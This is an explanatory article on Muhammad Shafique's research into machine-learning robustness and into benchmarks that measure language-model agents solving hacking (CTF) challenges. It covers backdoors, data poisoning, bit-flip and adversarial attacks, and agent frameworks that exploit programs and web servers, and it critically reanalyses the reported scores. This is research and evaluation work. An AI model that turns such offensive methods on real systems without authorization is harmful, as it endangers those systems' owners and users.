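# Muhammad Shafique on secure machine learning and the hacking ability of language models

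## Shafique's career and his research on robust machine learning

Muhammad Shafique is a professor of computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi, where he directs the eBRAIN Lab. Much of his research is about robustness, meaning whether a machine-learning system keeps working when a memory chip corrupts a number, a camera delivers a blurred picture or an attacker tampers with the input. He came to the subject from chip design. Since 2024 he has also co-written studies of how well language models can hack computer systems. Most of these papers have many authors, and Shafique is often named last, so the findings are not his alone.

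He studied engineering in Lahore and worked on video coding at Streaming Networks, a company, from 2003 to 2006. He then moved to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, where he received his PhD in 2011 and led a research group until 2016. NYU Tandon, the New York engineering school where he holds a second appointment, lists a 2011 best-paper award for "Reliable Software for Unreliable Hardware", a title that would also fit much of his later work. He became a full professor at TU Wien in Vienna in October 2016 and moved to Abu Dhabi in September 2020. His NYU biography there, *Muhammad Shafique*, also lists roles in the university's centres for cyber security and for quantum systems. These centres helped to fund some of the work described below.

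### The 2021 road map

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photo, into an answer by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products. During training, software adjusts the weights until the answers fit a set of examples. The trained network then processes new inputs, often on an accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks quickly and with little energy.

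Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed what can go wrong along this path. (IEEE Design & Test had published the survey in 2020.) They split robustness into security and reliability. A network is secure if no attacker can steal from it, tamper with its weights or hardware, or mislead it with a doctored input, and reliable if its behaviour stays the same despite manufacturing flaws, ageing parts and changing surroundings. For each danger they name the point of entry, which is the start of a threat model. A threat model states what an attacker or a fault can reach and change, and what the attacker can know.

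| Threat | Stage | What goes wrong | A defence and its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Mainly training | An attacker slips bad examples into the data | Training in-house; large networks need too much computing power |
| Backdoor | Training | The network learns to link a hidden trigger to a wrong answer | Deleting idle units; an attacker can use the busy ones |
| Hardware trojan | Chip design and manufacture | A malicious circuit leaks data or causes errors | Comparison with a trusted design; often none exists |
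| Adversarial example | Use | An input altered slightly, on purpose, makes the model get it wrong | Retraining on such inputs; the network may learn only the known attacks |
| Theft of the model or its data | Use | Answers, timing or power draw give away secrets | Blurring and added noise; often too weak |
| Hardware fault | Manufacture and use | Particles, heat or ageing corrupt numbers | Duplicate parts; they cost space and power |
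| Environmental noise | Use | Fog, glare or a new camera angle changes the input | More varied training data; no finite set covers the real world |

Several of these defences fail against an attacker who knows about them, and one such failure is relevant to the experiments below. Many attacks compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to each pixel most increases the network's error. A defender can block these attacks by hiding the gradient, which is called gradient masking. But this makes the network no more robust, because the attacker can estimate the gradient on a substitute network and use the altered image against the original network.

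Shafique and colleagues want protection that spans software and hardware because a failure in one component can spread to the next. With Rowhammer, for example, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can disturb the rows beside it, so a reliability flaw also gives an attacker a way in. They also want it because some devices can't easily duplicate hardware. Tesla puts two chips in its self-driving computer to tolerate faults, but a battery-powered sensor can hardly do the same. A mathematical proof of correct behaviour would be better still, but the exact methods available at the time of the survey could only handle networks of up to about 20,000 units.

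### Hardware faults

A bit flip is a stored 0 that becomes a 1, or the reverse, through a hardware fault or an attack. The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The stored exponent is the true exponent plus 127. Since 0.5 equals $1.0 \times 2^{-1}$, its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by only about 0.00000006. Trained weights are mostly close to zero, and every number smaller than 2 in size has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes a typical weight enormous.

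Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, flipped random bits in the memory holding the weights of two image classifiers and examined each layer's outputs. At higher fault rates, some outputs grew far larger than in a fault-free network. Their remedy acts on these outputs without changing the memory. An ordinary unit in these networks passes on any positive sum, however large. They replace it with a clipped version that treats any sum above a threshold, $T$, as a fault and outputs zero. The next layer then loses one signal, which a network can usually tolerate, instead of receiving an extremely large one. To set $T$, they recorded each layer's largest output on a sample of images, then searched below that maximum for the value that preserved the most accuracy across a range of fault rates. The method needs neither retraining nor the original training data, which helps a company that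 has bought a trained network.

They tested clipping on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, using AlexNet, an early image network that scores 72.8% there without faults. At a fault rate of five in ten million, clipping raised the network's average accuracy over 50 runs from 51.16% to 69.36%. Even at a tenth of that fault rate, the worst unprotected run scored 13.66%, barely better than guessing, while the worst run with clipping stayed close to the network's fault-free accuracy.

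For VGG-16, a deeper network, the authors report a gain of about 69 percentage points at a fault rate of one in 100,000. Another group found less benefit in *FitAct* (2021), which tested the same type of network on the same photos. There, clipping lost much of its benefit once the rate passed one in a million, though a version with finer-grained limits stayed effective at higher rates. The results may differ because the two groups trained or stored their networks differently. The road map also cites a study in which flips from 1 to 0 did more harm than flips from 0 to 1, the reverse of the pattern above. Which direction does more harm may depend on the number format.

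All these faults are random. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip is harder to defend against, and clipping has no effect on flips that leave every output below $T$. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) still cites the clipping method, along with DeepHammer, an attack that flips a chosen chain of bits.

### Spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, units exchange brief pulses over time instead of continuous values. Each arriving pulse adds its connection's weight to a running total, $V = \sum_i w_i s_i$, where $s_i$ marks a pulse on connection $i$. In the common "leaky" version, the total also decays slowly. When $V$ exceeds a threshold, the unit fires a pulse and the total resets. Usually, the network receives the same picture for a fixed time window, brighter pixels send more pulses, and the output unit that fires most gives the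 answer. Units that receive no pulses do almost no work, which makes these networks appealing for low-power chips.

Some researchers suspected that such networks also resist adversarial examples. In *Is Spiking Secure?*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019) compared a spiking network with an ordinary one that had the same number of layers and units. Both were 96 to 97% accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their attack needs only the network's output probabilities. In each round it changes the ten most promising pixels inside a small window, favouring busy areas where changes are harder to notice, and it stops when the visible change reaches a limit. They tested it on one image of a 5, trying to get it classified as a 3.

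The ordinary network initially gave the 5 a probability of 98.79%. After 15 rounds, it gave the 3 a probability of 63.67%. Against the spiking network, the same attack raised the probability of the 3 to 31.08% in round 20, but it fell to 11.80% in the next round. With a larger window, the 3 became the top prediction in round nine, at 50.60%, but then lost that position. The authors read this erratic pattern as a sign of greater robustness. But an attacker needs only one success and could stop at round nine. The image at that point had about half the visible change that the ordinary network had required with the same window (10.91 against 21.19 on the authors' scale). A test on one digit also cannot support a general claim.

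El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker full knowledge of the network in *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*. They trained many spiking versions of LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network, that differed only in firing threshold and time window, and discarded those below 70% accuracy. The attack changed each image in small steps along the gradient, keeping the total change within a budget, $\epsilon$. Of two versions that scored 95% and 97% on clean digits, one fell to 8% at $\epsilon = 1$ and the other lost only about 6% of its accuracy. The best setting beat an ordinary LeNet-5 by up to 85%, but a badly chosen one did worse than the ordinary network. Protection therefore comes from the settings rather than from spiking itself, and accuracy on clean images does not reveal which settings protect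 the network.

Even networks with the good settings may be less robust than they appear. A spiking unit either fires or stays silent, so the network's error has no true gradient and researchers substitute an approximation. If the approximation is poor, the attack is weak and the network looks more robust than it is. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) cites both of these studies, as well as an attack that uses a different approximation based on firing rates.

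Newer attacks target more than a model's output. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) concerns "sponge" attacks, which raise a spiking network's energy use and so undermine its main advantage, energy efficiency. NeuroAttack, which Shafique co-wrote earlier, combined the road map's hardware and software threats in a single attack. A doctored input makes a chosen unit fire, which triggers a hidden circuit that flips bits.

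### Edge devices

The road map's main concern was edge devices, the small computers in sensors, wearables and vehicles that process data on the spot. *TinyML* (Shafique, Theocharides and colleagues, 2021), a short conference paper, sets out the research problems for machine learning on the smallest of these devices, a field also called TinyML.

Saving resources can make a model more or less robust. Pruning saves memory by deleting units that contribute little. It also removes the idle units where a backdoor can hide, unless the attacker has planned for pruning. Lowering the supply voltage saves energy but makes bit flips more frequent, and the device has no room for the duplicate circuits that would catch them. Clipping looks attractive for such devices because it adds only a comparison to each unit.

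The spiking experiments of El-Allami and colleagues give a rough idea of how much robustness is lost through one such saving. With the firing threshold at 1 and a strong attack, a time window of 48 steps gave high robustness and a window of 32 only medium. If every step takes the same time, the shorter window gives an answer about a third sooner. They ran everything on a graphics processor, so how much energy this would save on a real spiking chip is guesswork. A designer also can't assume that a slightly longer window is slightly better, because some settings with accuracy below 16% were surrounded by settings above 89%.

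*Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI* (2021) offers a framework for choosing energy-saving and protective measures together, across software and hardware. The problem is still open, and the review *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (November 2026) calls for more research on robust models for tiny devices. It also warns that a model that saves energy on one platform may not do so on another. Shafique's lab has advertised for researchers to put small language and vision-language models on edge devices, in the NYU Abu Dhabi job posting *Post-Doctoral Associate in the Division of Engineering (Electrical and Computer Engineering)*.

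### Quantum models

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a blend of 0 and 1. When qubits are entangled, the state of one depends on another. In *AdvQuNN*, El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier that has one quantum layer. The layer processes the image in two-by-two blocks of pixels and rotates one qubit according to the brightness of each pixel. A fixed circuit then acts on the four qubits, and measuring them gives four numbers. An ordinary layer uses these numbers to classify the image.

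All three attacks assumed that the attacker knew the whole model. The simplest takes a single step, $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the network's error, so every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. The other two repeat smaller steps. On the MNIST digits, the accuracy of comparable classical networks fell to near zero after small changes, while the best quantum version kept more than 60% even under large ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, the quantum model kept around 40%. The paper summarises these results as up to 60% and 40% higher robustness. More entanglement mostly went with more robustness on the digits, but a random circuit did best on the clothing images, so the paper offers no general rule.

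These numbers are uncertain because each run used only 50 training images and 30 test images, so a single test image moves the score by more than three points, although each experiment was repeated seven times. It is stranger that accuracy levels off above 60% at high $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at $\epsilon = 1$ the attacker can turn any pixel fully black or white, and could even draw a different digit. An effective attack with that much freedom should push accuracy close to zero, so the plateau suggests that the attack was badly aimed, as with gradient masking.

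A follow-up by the same team strengthens the suspicion. In *RobQuNNs*, El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) again found up to 60% higher robustness under direct attack. But when they made adversarial images on one type of network and tested them on the other, the quantum model was no more resistant, whatever its circuit. In the first paper, they had attributed its robustness to the quantum layer filtering out extreme noise, but such a filter should also weaken attacks made on another network.

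A different group has since reported a similar result on real hardware. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) finds that quantum networks are significantly more robust than classical networks on identical tasks, and attributes this to quantum noise that weakens the gradient. Even if this effect is real, it may offer little protection against an attacker who gets the gradient elsewhere.

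### From damaged images to hacking tests

The lab's latest robustness study leaves attackers out. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, took vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and gave them multiple-choice problems in chemistry and mathematics with pictures that they had blurred, faded, cropped or rotated. In the road map's terms this is environmental noise. For each kind of damage they combine four measures with equal weight:

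- the share of accuracy lost, $1 - A_{\text{damaged}}/A_{\text{clean}}$
- the change in how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy
- the narrowing of its answers towards a few options
- the severity of the new mistakes

High accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness, much as with the digit-reading spiking networks six years earlier. The ranking by this index needs some care because some models reveal no confidence values, and for those the authors average the other three measures. They say this neither helps nor hurts any model, but that is true only if the missing measure would have been close to the average of the other three.

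In 2024 Shafique and his co-authors began testing how well language models can hack. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables it to answer questions and write code. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, in which it runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. The agent framework is the software around the model, made up of its prompts, tools, memory and division of work. Capture the flag (CTF) is a security contest in which solving a challenge reveals a secret string, the flag. Researchers collect these challenges into a fixed set of test tasks, called a benchmark, and report the solve rate, which is the share of challenges for which the system found the correct flag. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data or within its reach during the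 test. It can inflate the solve rate.

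## Measuring language models on hacking contests, 2024

New York University's annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week (CSAW) includes a CTF contest with a qualifying round in September and a final in November. In 2023 the NYU Center for Cybersecurity announced a new CSAW competition, the LLM Attack Challenge, in which students had to solve CTF challenges with the help of a language model. The contests gave Shafique and his co-authors challenges and the scores of human teams, which they used for two studies in 2024. All the scores below are for models of that time.

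### Twenty-six challenges

In February 2024, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, started from the 37 challenges of the 2023 qualifying round. They dropped one that required looking at images, one that required the chat service Discord, and nine exercises in incident response that depended heavily on people. The remaining 26 fall into six categories:

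- cryptography (4): breaking a cipher or predicting a supposedly random number
- forensics (2): recovering hidden information from files
- "pwn" (6): exploiting a flaw in a running program to take control of it
- reverse engineering (6): working out what a program does, often without its source code
- web (4): exploiting a flaw in a website
- miscellaneous (4): anything else, such as an Android app or a simulated stock market

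A challenge lost value as more teams solved it, so its final value is a rough measure of difficulty. The values ranged from 10 to 500 points. To solve "baby's first", worth 25 points, the player only has to read a short Python file that contains the flag.

Eight student teams attempted these 26 challenges in the LLM Attack Challenge. They could search the web and use ordinary security tools, but the solution had to come from the model, and they had to hand in the conversation as proof. All eight used ChatGPT. The best team solved 12 challenges, the worst solved two, and the average was about six. People often supplied the idea on the harder challenges, so the score of 12 reflects the team's work as well as the model's. In one challenge, a file of numbers hides a QR code, and both teams that solved it had told ChatGPT to turn the numbers into a QR image.

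The researchers also tried 21 of the challenges on chat versions of the models, with a person pasting in the material and running the code the model returned. ChatGPT solved 11, Claude six and Google's Bard two. The models often identified what a challenge required but got the details wrong. Claude explained the right steps in nine cases without producing the flag, and it failed the QR challenge three times because of miscalculations. DeepSeek Coder, an open model, solved a cryptography challenge after a person added one sentence asking it to generate an image with its Python code.

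For the fully automated run, the authors removed the person and built an agent framework around GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. The framework starts a container, an isolated package of software that behaves the same on any machine. The container holds a Linux system with compilers, debuggers and other tools. If the challenge needs a server, a second container provides one on the same private network. The model receives the name, category, point value, description and files of the challenge, and then works with six tools:

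- run a command
- create a file
- disassemble a program into processor instructions
- decompile it into something close to its source code
- check a flag
- give up

If the model stops to ask for input, it receives a standard message to proceed using its best judgement. A run ends when the model finds the flag, gives up, fills its context window or reaches 30 rounds. Unlike the GPT models, Mixtral could not call tools by itself, which probably hurt its performance.

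The paper includes one complete run, on a reverse-engineering challenge worth 50 points. GPT-4 checked the file type, decompiled the main function and found that the program compared the user's password with a plain-text string, which was the flag. It submitted the string after 22 seconds.

Over ten runs per challenge, GPT-4 solved 12 of the 26 challenges, GPT-3.5 solved six and Mixtral five. GPT-4 alone matched the best team that had used ChatGPT. It succeeded in 53% of its attempts at reverse engineering, 40% at miscellaneous challenges, 37% at pwn, 16% at web and none at cryptography. The authors contrast the pwn result with an average of 12% for the student teams, but their table of team results shows 14 solves out of a possible 48, or 29%, so GPT-4's lead in pwn was much smaller.

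GPT-4 returned no solution or gave up in 37% of its failures, offered a wrong flag in 29%, and misused the command line in 25%. GPT-3.5 ended without a solution in 47% of its failures.

### How GPT-4 came 135th

The student teams were few, so the authors also compared the models with the 1,176 teams in the original qualifying round. They used that round's scoreboard to total each team's points on only the 26 challenges. GPT-4's 12 solves were worth 1,319 points, which would have placed it 135th, in the top 11.5%. GPT-3.5 would have come 588th with 235 points, and Mixtral 613th with 210. The human teams' mean score was 587 points and their median was 225.

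The point values in the paper's appendix show that GPT-4 got most of its points from two high-value challenges. Fourteen challenges are worth at most 186 points each, and the other 12 are worth at least 389 each. GPT-4 must have solved exactly two of the high-value ones. One high-value challenge and the 11 best low-value ones would give at most 1,278 points, which is too few, while three high-value challenges and the nine lowest-value ones would give far too many. The two high-value challenges it solved brought in at least 839 points, nearly two thirds of its total. Without them, GPT-4 would have had at most 480 points, less than the human mean.

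Shao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did better than 88.5% of human players. The ranking supports this for this set of challenges if "players" is changed to "teams", but the standard was low. NYU Abu Dhabi describes the CSAW contest as entry-level and for university students. A team could almost reach the median by solving the six easiest challenges, which total 210 points. The best team scored 5,967 of the 6,455 points available, which is consistent with missing only one challenge, worth 488 points.

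The choice of challenges also favoured the models. The researchers removed those that a text-only program could not attempt or that depended on people, while the human teams had spread their time over all 37. The models also benefited from ten fresh runs at each challenge, although people can try again after a failure too. GPT-4 was better than a typical entrant at the kind of challenge it could attempt, but far behind the strongest teams.

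### NYU CTF Bench

Twenty-six challenges from one round are too few for a reliable measure. Later in 2024, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues built a public benchmark from the CSAW contests of 2017 to 2023, described in *NYU CTF Bench* and presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They began with 568 challenges and validated 200. (The paper's conclusion gives the initial number as 567, and their conference slides give it as 528.) The 200 are not a random sample, since the researchers had not finished checking the others and left out incident response because it is harder to validate.

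Old challenges are hard to preserve because they may depend on software versions that no longer install easily. The authors packed each server into a ready-made container and checked that other machines could connect to it. For challenges without a server, they checked the files for anything missing. Each challenge has a data file containing its name, description, list of files, network address and correct flag. The model may see everything in it except the flag. The server's source code is also hidden unless contestants received it in the original contest. A program can score an answer by comparing it with the flag.

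These checks did not catch everything. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a later project that trained hacking agents, found eight challenges that would not start because of missing network settings or files, and repaired two more. If all eight were already broken in 2024, excluding them would barely change the scores below. Ten solves would be 5.2% of 192 challenges instead of 5% of 200.

The new framework offered the same six tools. For models without built-in support for tool requests, it translated the requests into a structured text format. Each model had five attempts at every challenge and 48 hours in total, a time limit meant to match the contests. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of the five attempts succeeded, so the solve rate is a more lenient measure than the success rate of a single attempt.

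The authors report a percentage for each category but no overall score. The totals follow from the category sizes. For GPT-4:

$$0.0667 \times 15 + 0.0769 \times 39 + 0.0980 \times 51 + 0.0526 \times 19 \approx 1 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 10$$

The same calculation for each model gives these numbers of solves:

| Category | Challenges | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
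| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pwn | 39 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Web | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Solve rate | | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Mixtral and LLaMA 3, another open model, solved no challenges. GPT-4's lead of two challenges is too small to rank it reliably above the other two models that solved any, and the differences within categories are even smaller. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, calculate the same 5% for GPT-4, and their own best agent solved 54.7% of the 192 challenges that still start.

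Giving up was the most common failure for all three models that solved anything:

| Share of failures (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 38 | 47 | 53 |
| Ran out of rounds | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Wrong answer | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Could not connect | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Text too long | 5 | 25 | 0 |

Some of this giving up comes from the framework. In the February study, the authors added the give-up tool to save money, because stuck models kept saying in different words that they could make no progress. When a model gives up early, the results don't show what it might have achieved by persisting.

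Every recorded failure by Mixtral and LLaMA 3 was a wrong answer. This is suspicious because in February Mixtral had solved five challenges and failed in many different ways. The uniformity suggests a problem with the translated tool requests or with how the framework recorded answers, at least as much as a lack of skill.

The researchers looked more closely at one web challenge, "smug-dino", using 31 transcripts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The name is a clue to request smuggling, an attack that hides one web request inside another. The site also gave a hint to players who first identified its server software, but 97% of the runs never obtained it. Most runs then used general-purpose scanning tools. GPT-4 still found the flag in 47% of its runs, typically by inferring the attack from the server's headers and redirections, while GPT-3.5 never found it. At GPT-4's success rate, a single attempt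 is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a challenge, whereas five attempts would produce at least one success about 96% of the time.

### Comparing the benchmark scores with human teams

Shao and colleagues also set the models' points beside those of human teams in four rounds:

| Round | Teams | Human mean | Human median | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 qualifier | 884 | 852 | 884 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
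| 2022 final | 53 | 1,773 | 1,321 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2023 qualifier | 1,176 | 587 | 225 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 final | 51 | 1,433 | 945 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They highlight Claude 3's 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the human median of 1,321. Finalists had already passed a qualifier, so this is a harder comparison than the one in February. But Claude 3 was below the mean of 1,773, and its score came from very few solves. Three challenges at the maximum of 500 points each are enough for 1,500. With one fewer, Claude 3 would have had 1,000 points and finished below the median. It scored nothing in either round of 2023. Of the 12 scores in the table, only this one and GPT-4's 300 in the 2023 qualifier beat the human median, and none beat the mean.

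The human figures also need care. The median human score for the 2022 qualifier equals the number of teams, which may be a copying error. The table lists 26 challenges for the 2022 final, but the benchmark contains only 11 from that round. If the human scores cover all 26, far fewer points were available to the models. However, every score the models earned in 2022 is a multiple of 500, which could mean that the authors counted challenges at their maximum value even where human teams had received less. That would favour the models.

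The 2023 qualifier allows a check, because both studies used it. GPT-4 scored 1,319 points in the first and 300 in the second, a loss of 1,019. The papers document several differences:

- **Attempts:** GPT-4 had ten runs per challenge in February and five for the benchmark.
- **Framework:** The authors rebuilt the software that loads challenges and formats prompts, and added the 48-hour limit.
- **Model version:** The run printed in February used GPT-4's November 2023 version. The benchmark framework also supported one from January 2024, and the paper does not identify which version produced the scores.
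- **Challenges:** The benchmark has 22 of the 26 challenges.
- **Point values:** At least one challenge, "rebug 1", is worth 50 points in one paper and 75 in the other.

Challenges missing from the benchmark explain part of the loss. GPT-4 solved no cryptography challenges in February. Given that and the point values in the appendix, only one pair of high-scoring challenges fits its total of 1,319 points from 12 solves. The benchmark leaves out one of that pair, a pwn challenge worth 453 points, and a ten-point challenge that GPT-4 may have solved. These two omissions account for at most 463 points, less than half of the loss.

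GPT-3.5's results show that fewer attempts cannot explain the rest. It fell from 235 points to zero on the same qualifier. In February it succeeded in half of its 40 attempts at miscellaneous challenges. It solved only six challenges in total, and at least four of them must have been in other categories, so at most two were miscellaneous. It must therefore have solved both of those in all ten runs. Its low score rules out the two worth the most points, which leaves the ten-point challenge and "android-dropper", an app that hides code inside itself.

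"Android-dropper" is also in the benchmark, and a model that had solved it in ten out of ten attempts should have solved it at least once in five. The benchmark paper prints part of a run in which a model finds the challenge's flag. But in the same paper's results, GPT-4 has no miscellaneous solves, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 have no points in that qualifier. The printed run may come from outside the main experiment, or the tables may contain a mistake. Neither paper explains the remaining drop in scores.

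## Building better hacking agents, 2024 and 2025

The 2024 agent framework used one model for everything, and that model kept the whole history in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Long outputs could fill the window, and a model that spent many rounds on one detail could lose track of the challenge. Shafique and his co-authors then worked on EnIGMA, D-CIPHER and CRAKEN, three frameworks that address these problems. The best solve rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 5% in the original study to 22%. The models were improving at the same time, so the frameworks may account for only part of the increase.

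### EnIGMA: one agent with better tools

Talor Abramovich and colleagues, including Shafique, released EnIGMA in September 2024. It kept a single agent but changed how the agent works with other programs. The earlier framework ran a command, waited for it to finish and returned the output. This doesn't suit a debugger, which pauses a program for inspection, or a challenge server that sends a question and waits for a reply. EnIGMA's interactive tools keep these sessions open over many rounds. *Cyber-Zero*, which reuses EnIGMA's interface, lists commands for stepping through a program in a debugger and for sending a server one line at a time.

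EnIGMA also has a summariser, which uses a separate language model call to condense long outputs before the main agent reads them. Worked demonstrations show the agent how to use the more complicated tools.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) questioned whether an agent needs interactive tools like EnIGMA's. EnIGMA had solved 72 of the 100 high-school-level challenges in InterCode-CTF. Their simpler agent, which had no interactive tools, wrote down its reasoning before each command and made a plan partway through. It solved 81 of 85 challenges, with up to five attempts at each. They had removed the other 15, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer existed. Even if all 72 of EnIGMA's solves were among the remaining 85, its success rate on them would be 85%, against 95% for the plain agent. The comparison shows that easy challenges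 don't require interactive tools, but it is little evidence about harder ones.

The older style of tools does seem to hinder models, however. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that models had many difficulties with static command lines. Its framework, CTFAgent, makes the command line interactive and gives the model hints on using difficult tools.

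### D-CIPHER: a planner and its executors

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents, as human CTF teams do. An auto-prompter explores the challenge for up to five rounds and writes instructions for solving it. A planner reads these instructions and hands out tasks one at a time. For each task, the framework starts a new executor with an empty history, and the executor returns a short summary when it finishes. The planner never reads the executor's long outputs, which keeps the planner's history short. It can run commands but has no tools for creating files or decompiling programs, so it has to delegate most of the work. Only the planner can submit a flag or give up. All the agents share one Linux container and a budget of $3 per challenge.

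The paper follows the agents through the QR-code challenge from the 2023 qualifier:

1. The auto-prompter reads the file and the challenge description. It suggests treating the numbers as a grid, turning the grid into an image and decoding the QR code.
2. The planner delegates two small tasks, both of them to examine the file.
3. The executors return short summaries of its contents.
4. The planner uses the summaries to decide how to convert the numbers, then delegates the conversion and the reading of the flag.

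The table gives results on NYU CTF Bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It includes CRAKEN, the next framework. "Rerun baseline" is the original single-agent framework, which Udeshi and colleagues reran with newer models.

| Framework | Solved (of 200) | Solve rate | Average cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun baseline | 26 | 13.0% | not given |
| EnIGMA | 27 | 13.5% | $0.35 |
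| D-CIPHER | 38 | 19.0% | $0.52 |
| D-CIPHER without planner | 28 | 14.0% | $0.36 |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 44 | 22.0% | $0.74 |
| CRAKEN, text search | 42 | 21.0% | $0.68 |
| CRAKEN, text and graph search | 44 | 22.0% | $0.86 |

Without the planner, a single executor follows the auto-prompter's instructions, and the score falls almost to the baseline. This suggests that D-CIPHER's advantage comes from the planner and its executors. The auto-prompter seems to have hurt performance with this model, since removing it added six solves. All of the net gain came from pwn challenges, where solves rose from five to 11.

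Udeshi and colleagues examined five pwn challenges that D-CIPHER solved only without the auto-prompter. In one, a string in the code had misled the auto-prompter. In two, it had failed to write useful instructions. In the other two, it had described a workable approach but the planner had failed anyway, which may just have been bad luck. They still argue that the auto-prompter helps overall, because it lowers the cost per solve and because scores fell without it in other tests. But scores fell by only two challenges with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by only one of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a benchmark drawn from professional contests.

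Splitting work among agents can also lose information. In a cryptography challenge called "collision_course", with GPT-4o, each new D-CIPHER executor had to re-examine the files the previous one had produced, which introduced errors. EnIGMA solved this challenge because its single agent kept refining one script. In "gibberish_check", a reverse-engineering challenge, however, D-CIPHER's planner passed useful findings from one executor to the next and solved it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while EnIGMA resorted to guessing flags.

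### CRAKEN: looking up past solutions

Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *CRAKEN*, gave D-CIPHER a library of 1,298 write-ups, in which contestants explain how they solved past CTF challenges. They left out every write-up from a CSAW contest, because these could give away solutions to the benchmark. (This can't remove anything that the model saw in its training data.) When the planner delegates a task, the framework looks for a helpful hint:

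1. A language model condenses the task into a search query, and the framework retrieves matching documents.
2. The model checks whether the documents are relevant. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and the search starts again.
3. The model writes a hint based on the documents.
4. It checks that the documents support the hint. If they don't, the framework tries again.
5. It checks that the hint answers the query. If so, the executor receives the hint. Otherwise the model rewrites the query.

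The framework stops after a set number of tries, and the executor then works without a hint. Only 43.8% of retrieved documents passed the relevance check, and 72.7% of the hints failed the check for support in the documents.

The standard version finds documents whose text resembles the query. Another version also searches a graph of concepts and the links between them. The graph version solved two more challenges overall, gaining at least five in other categories but losing at least three in reverse engineering.

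Shao and colleagues describe CRAKEN's 22.0% as a three-point improvement over D-CIPHER's 19.0%, but D-CIPHER had already reached 22.0% without its auto-prompter, at a lower cost per solve. CRAKEN beat D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but did worse with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Across all five models, CRAKEN solved 129 of 1,000 challenges and D-CIPHER solved 127.

The choice of library also seemed to matter. CRAKEN scored 17.5% with pieces of program code in place of write-ups, 16.0% with ready-made attack scripts, and 15.5% with all three kinds of material. The CRAKEN paper concludes that step-by-step explanations help more than code, but all three scores are below the 19.0% that D-CIPHER achieved with no library. The six versions of CRAKEN that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet average 18.2%, so quoting only the best score overstates the method's performance.

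### How much is chance?

Even if two agents are equally good, one will usually score higher. With 200 challenges and a solve rate near 20%, the standard error, a measure of the typical chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores it is about four points, so a gain of two or three points is well within the range of luck.

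Since the agents attempted the same challenges, a sharper test is to count only those that one agent solved and the other failed. The appendix of the CRAKEN paper lists the solves for three agents, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard version of CRAKEN solved nine challenges that D-CIPHER failed, and D-CIPHER solved five that CRAKEN failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. One of CRAKEN's nine, "smug-dino", is little evidence of a new ability, because CRAKEN solved it once and GPT-4 had already solved it in nearly half of its runs in 2024.

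D-CIPHER's lead over EnIGMA is better supported. D-CIPHER solved 16 challenges that EnIGMA failed, while EnIGMA solved five that D-CIPHER failed. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. The difference is probably not due to luck, but something other than the framework may explain it.

### Framework or model?

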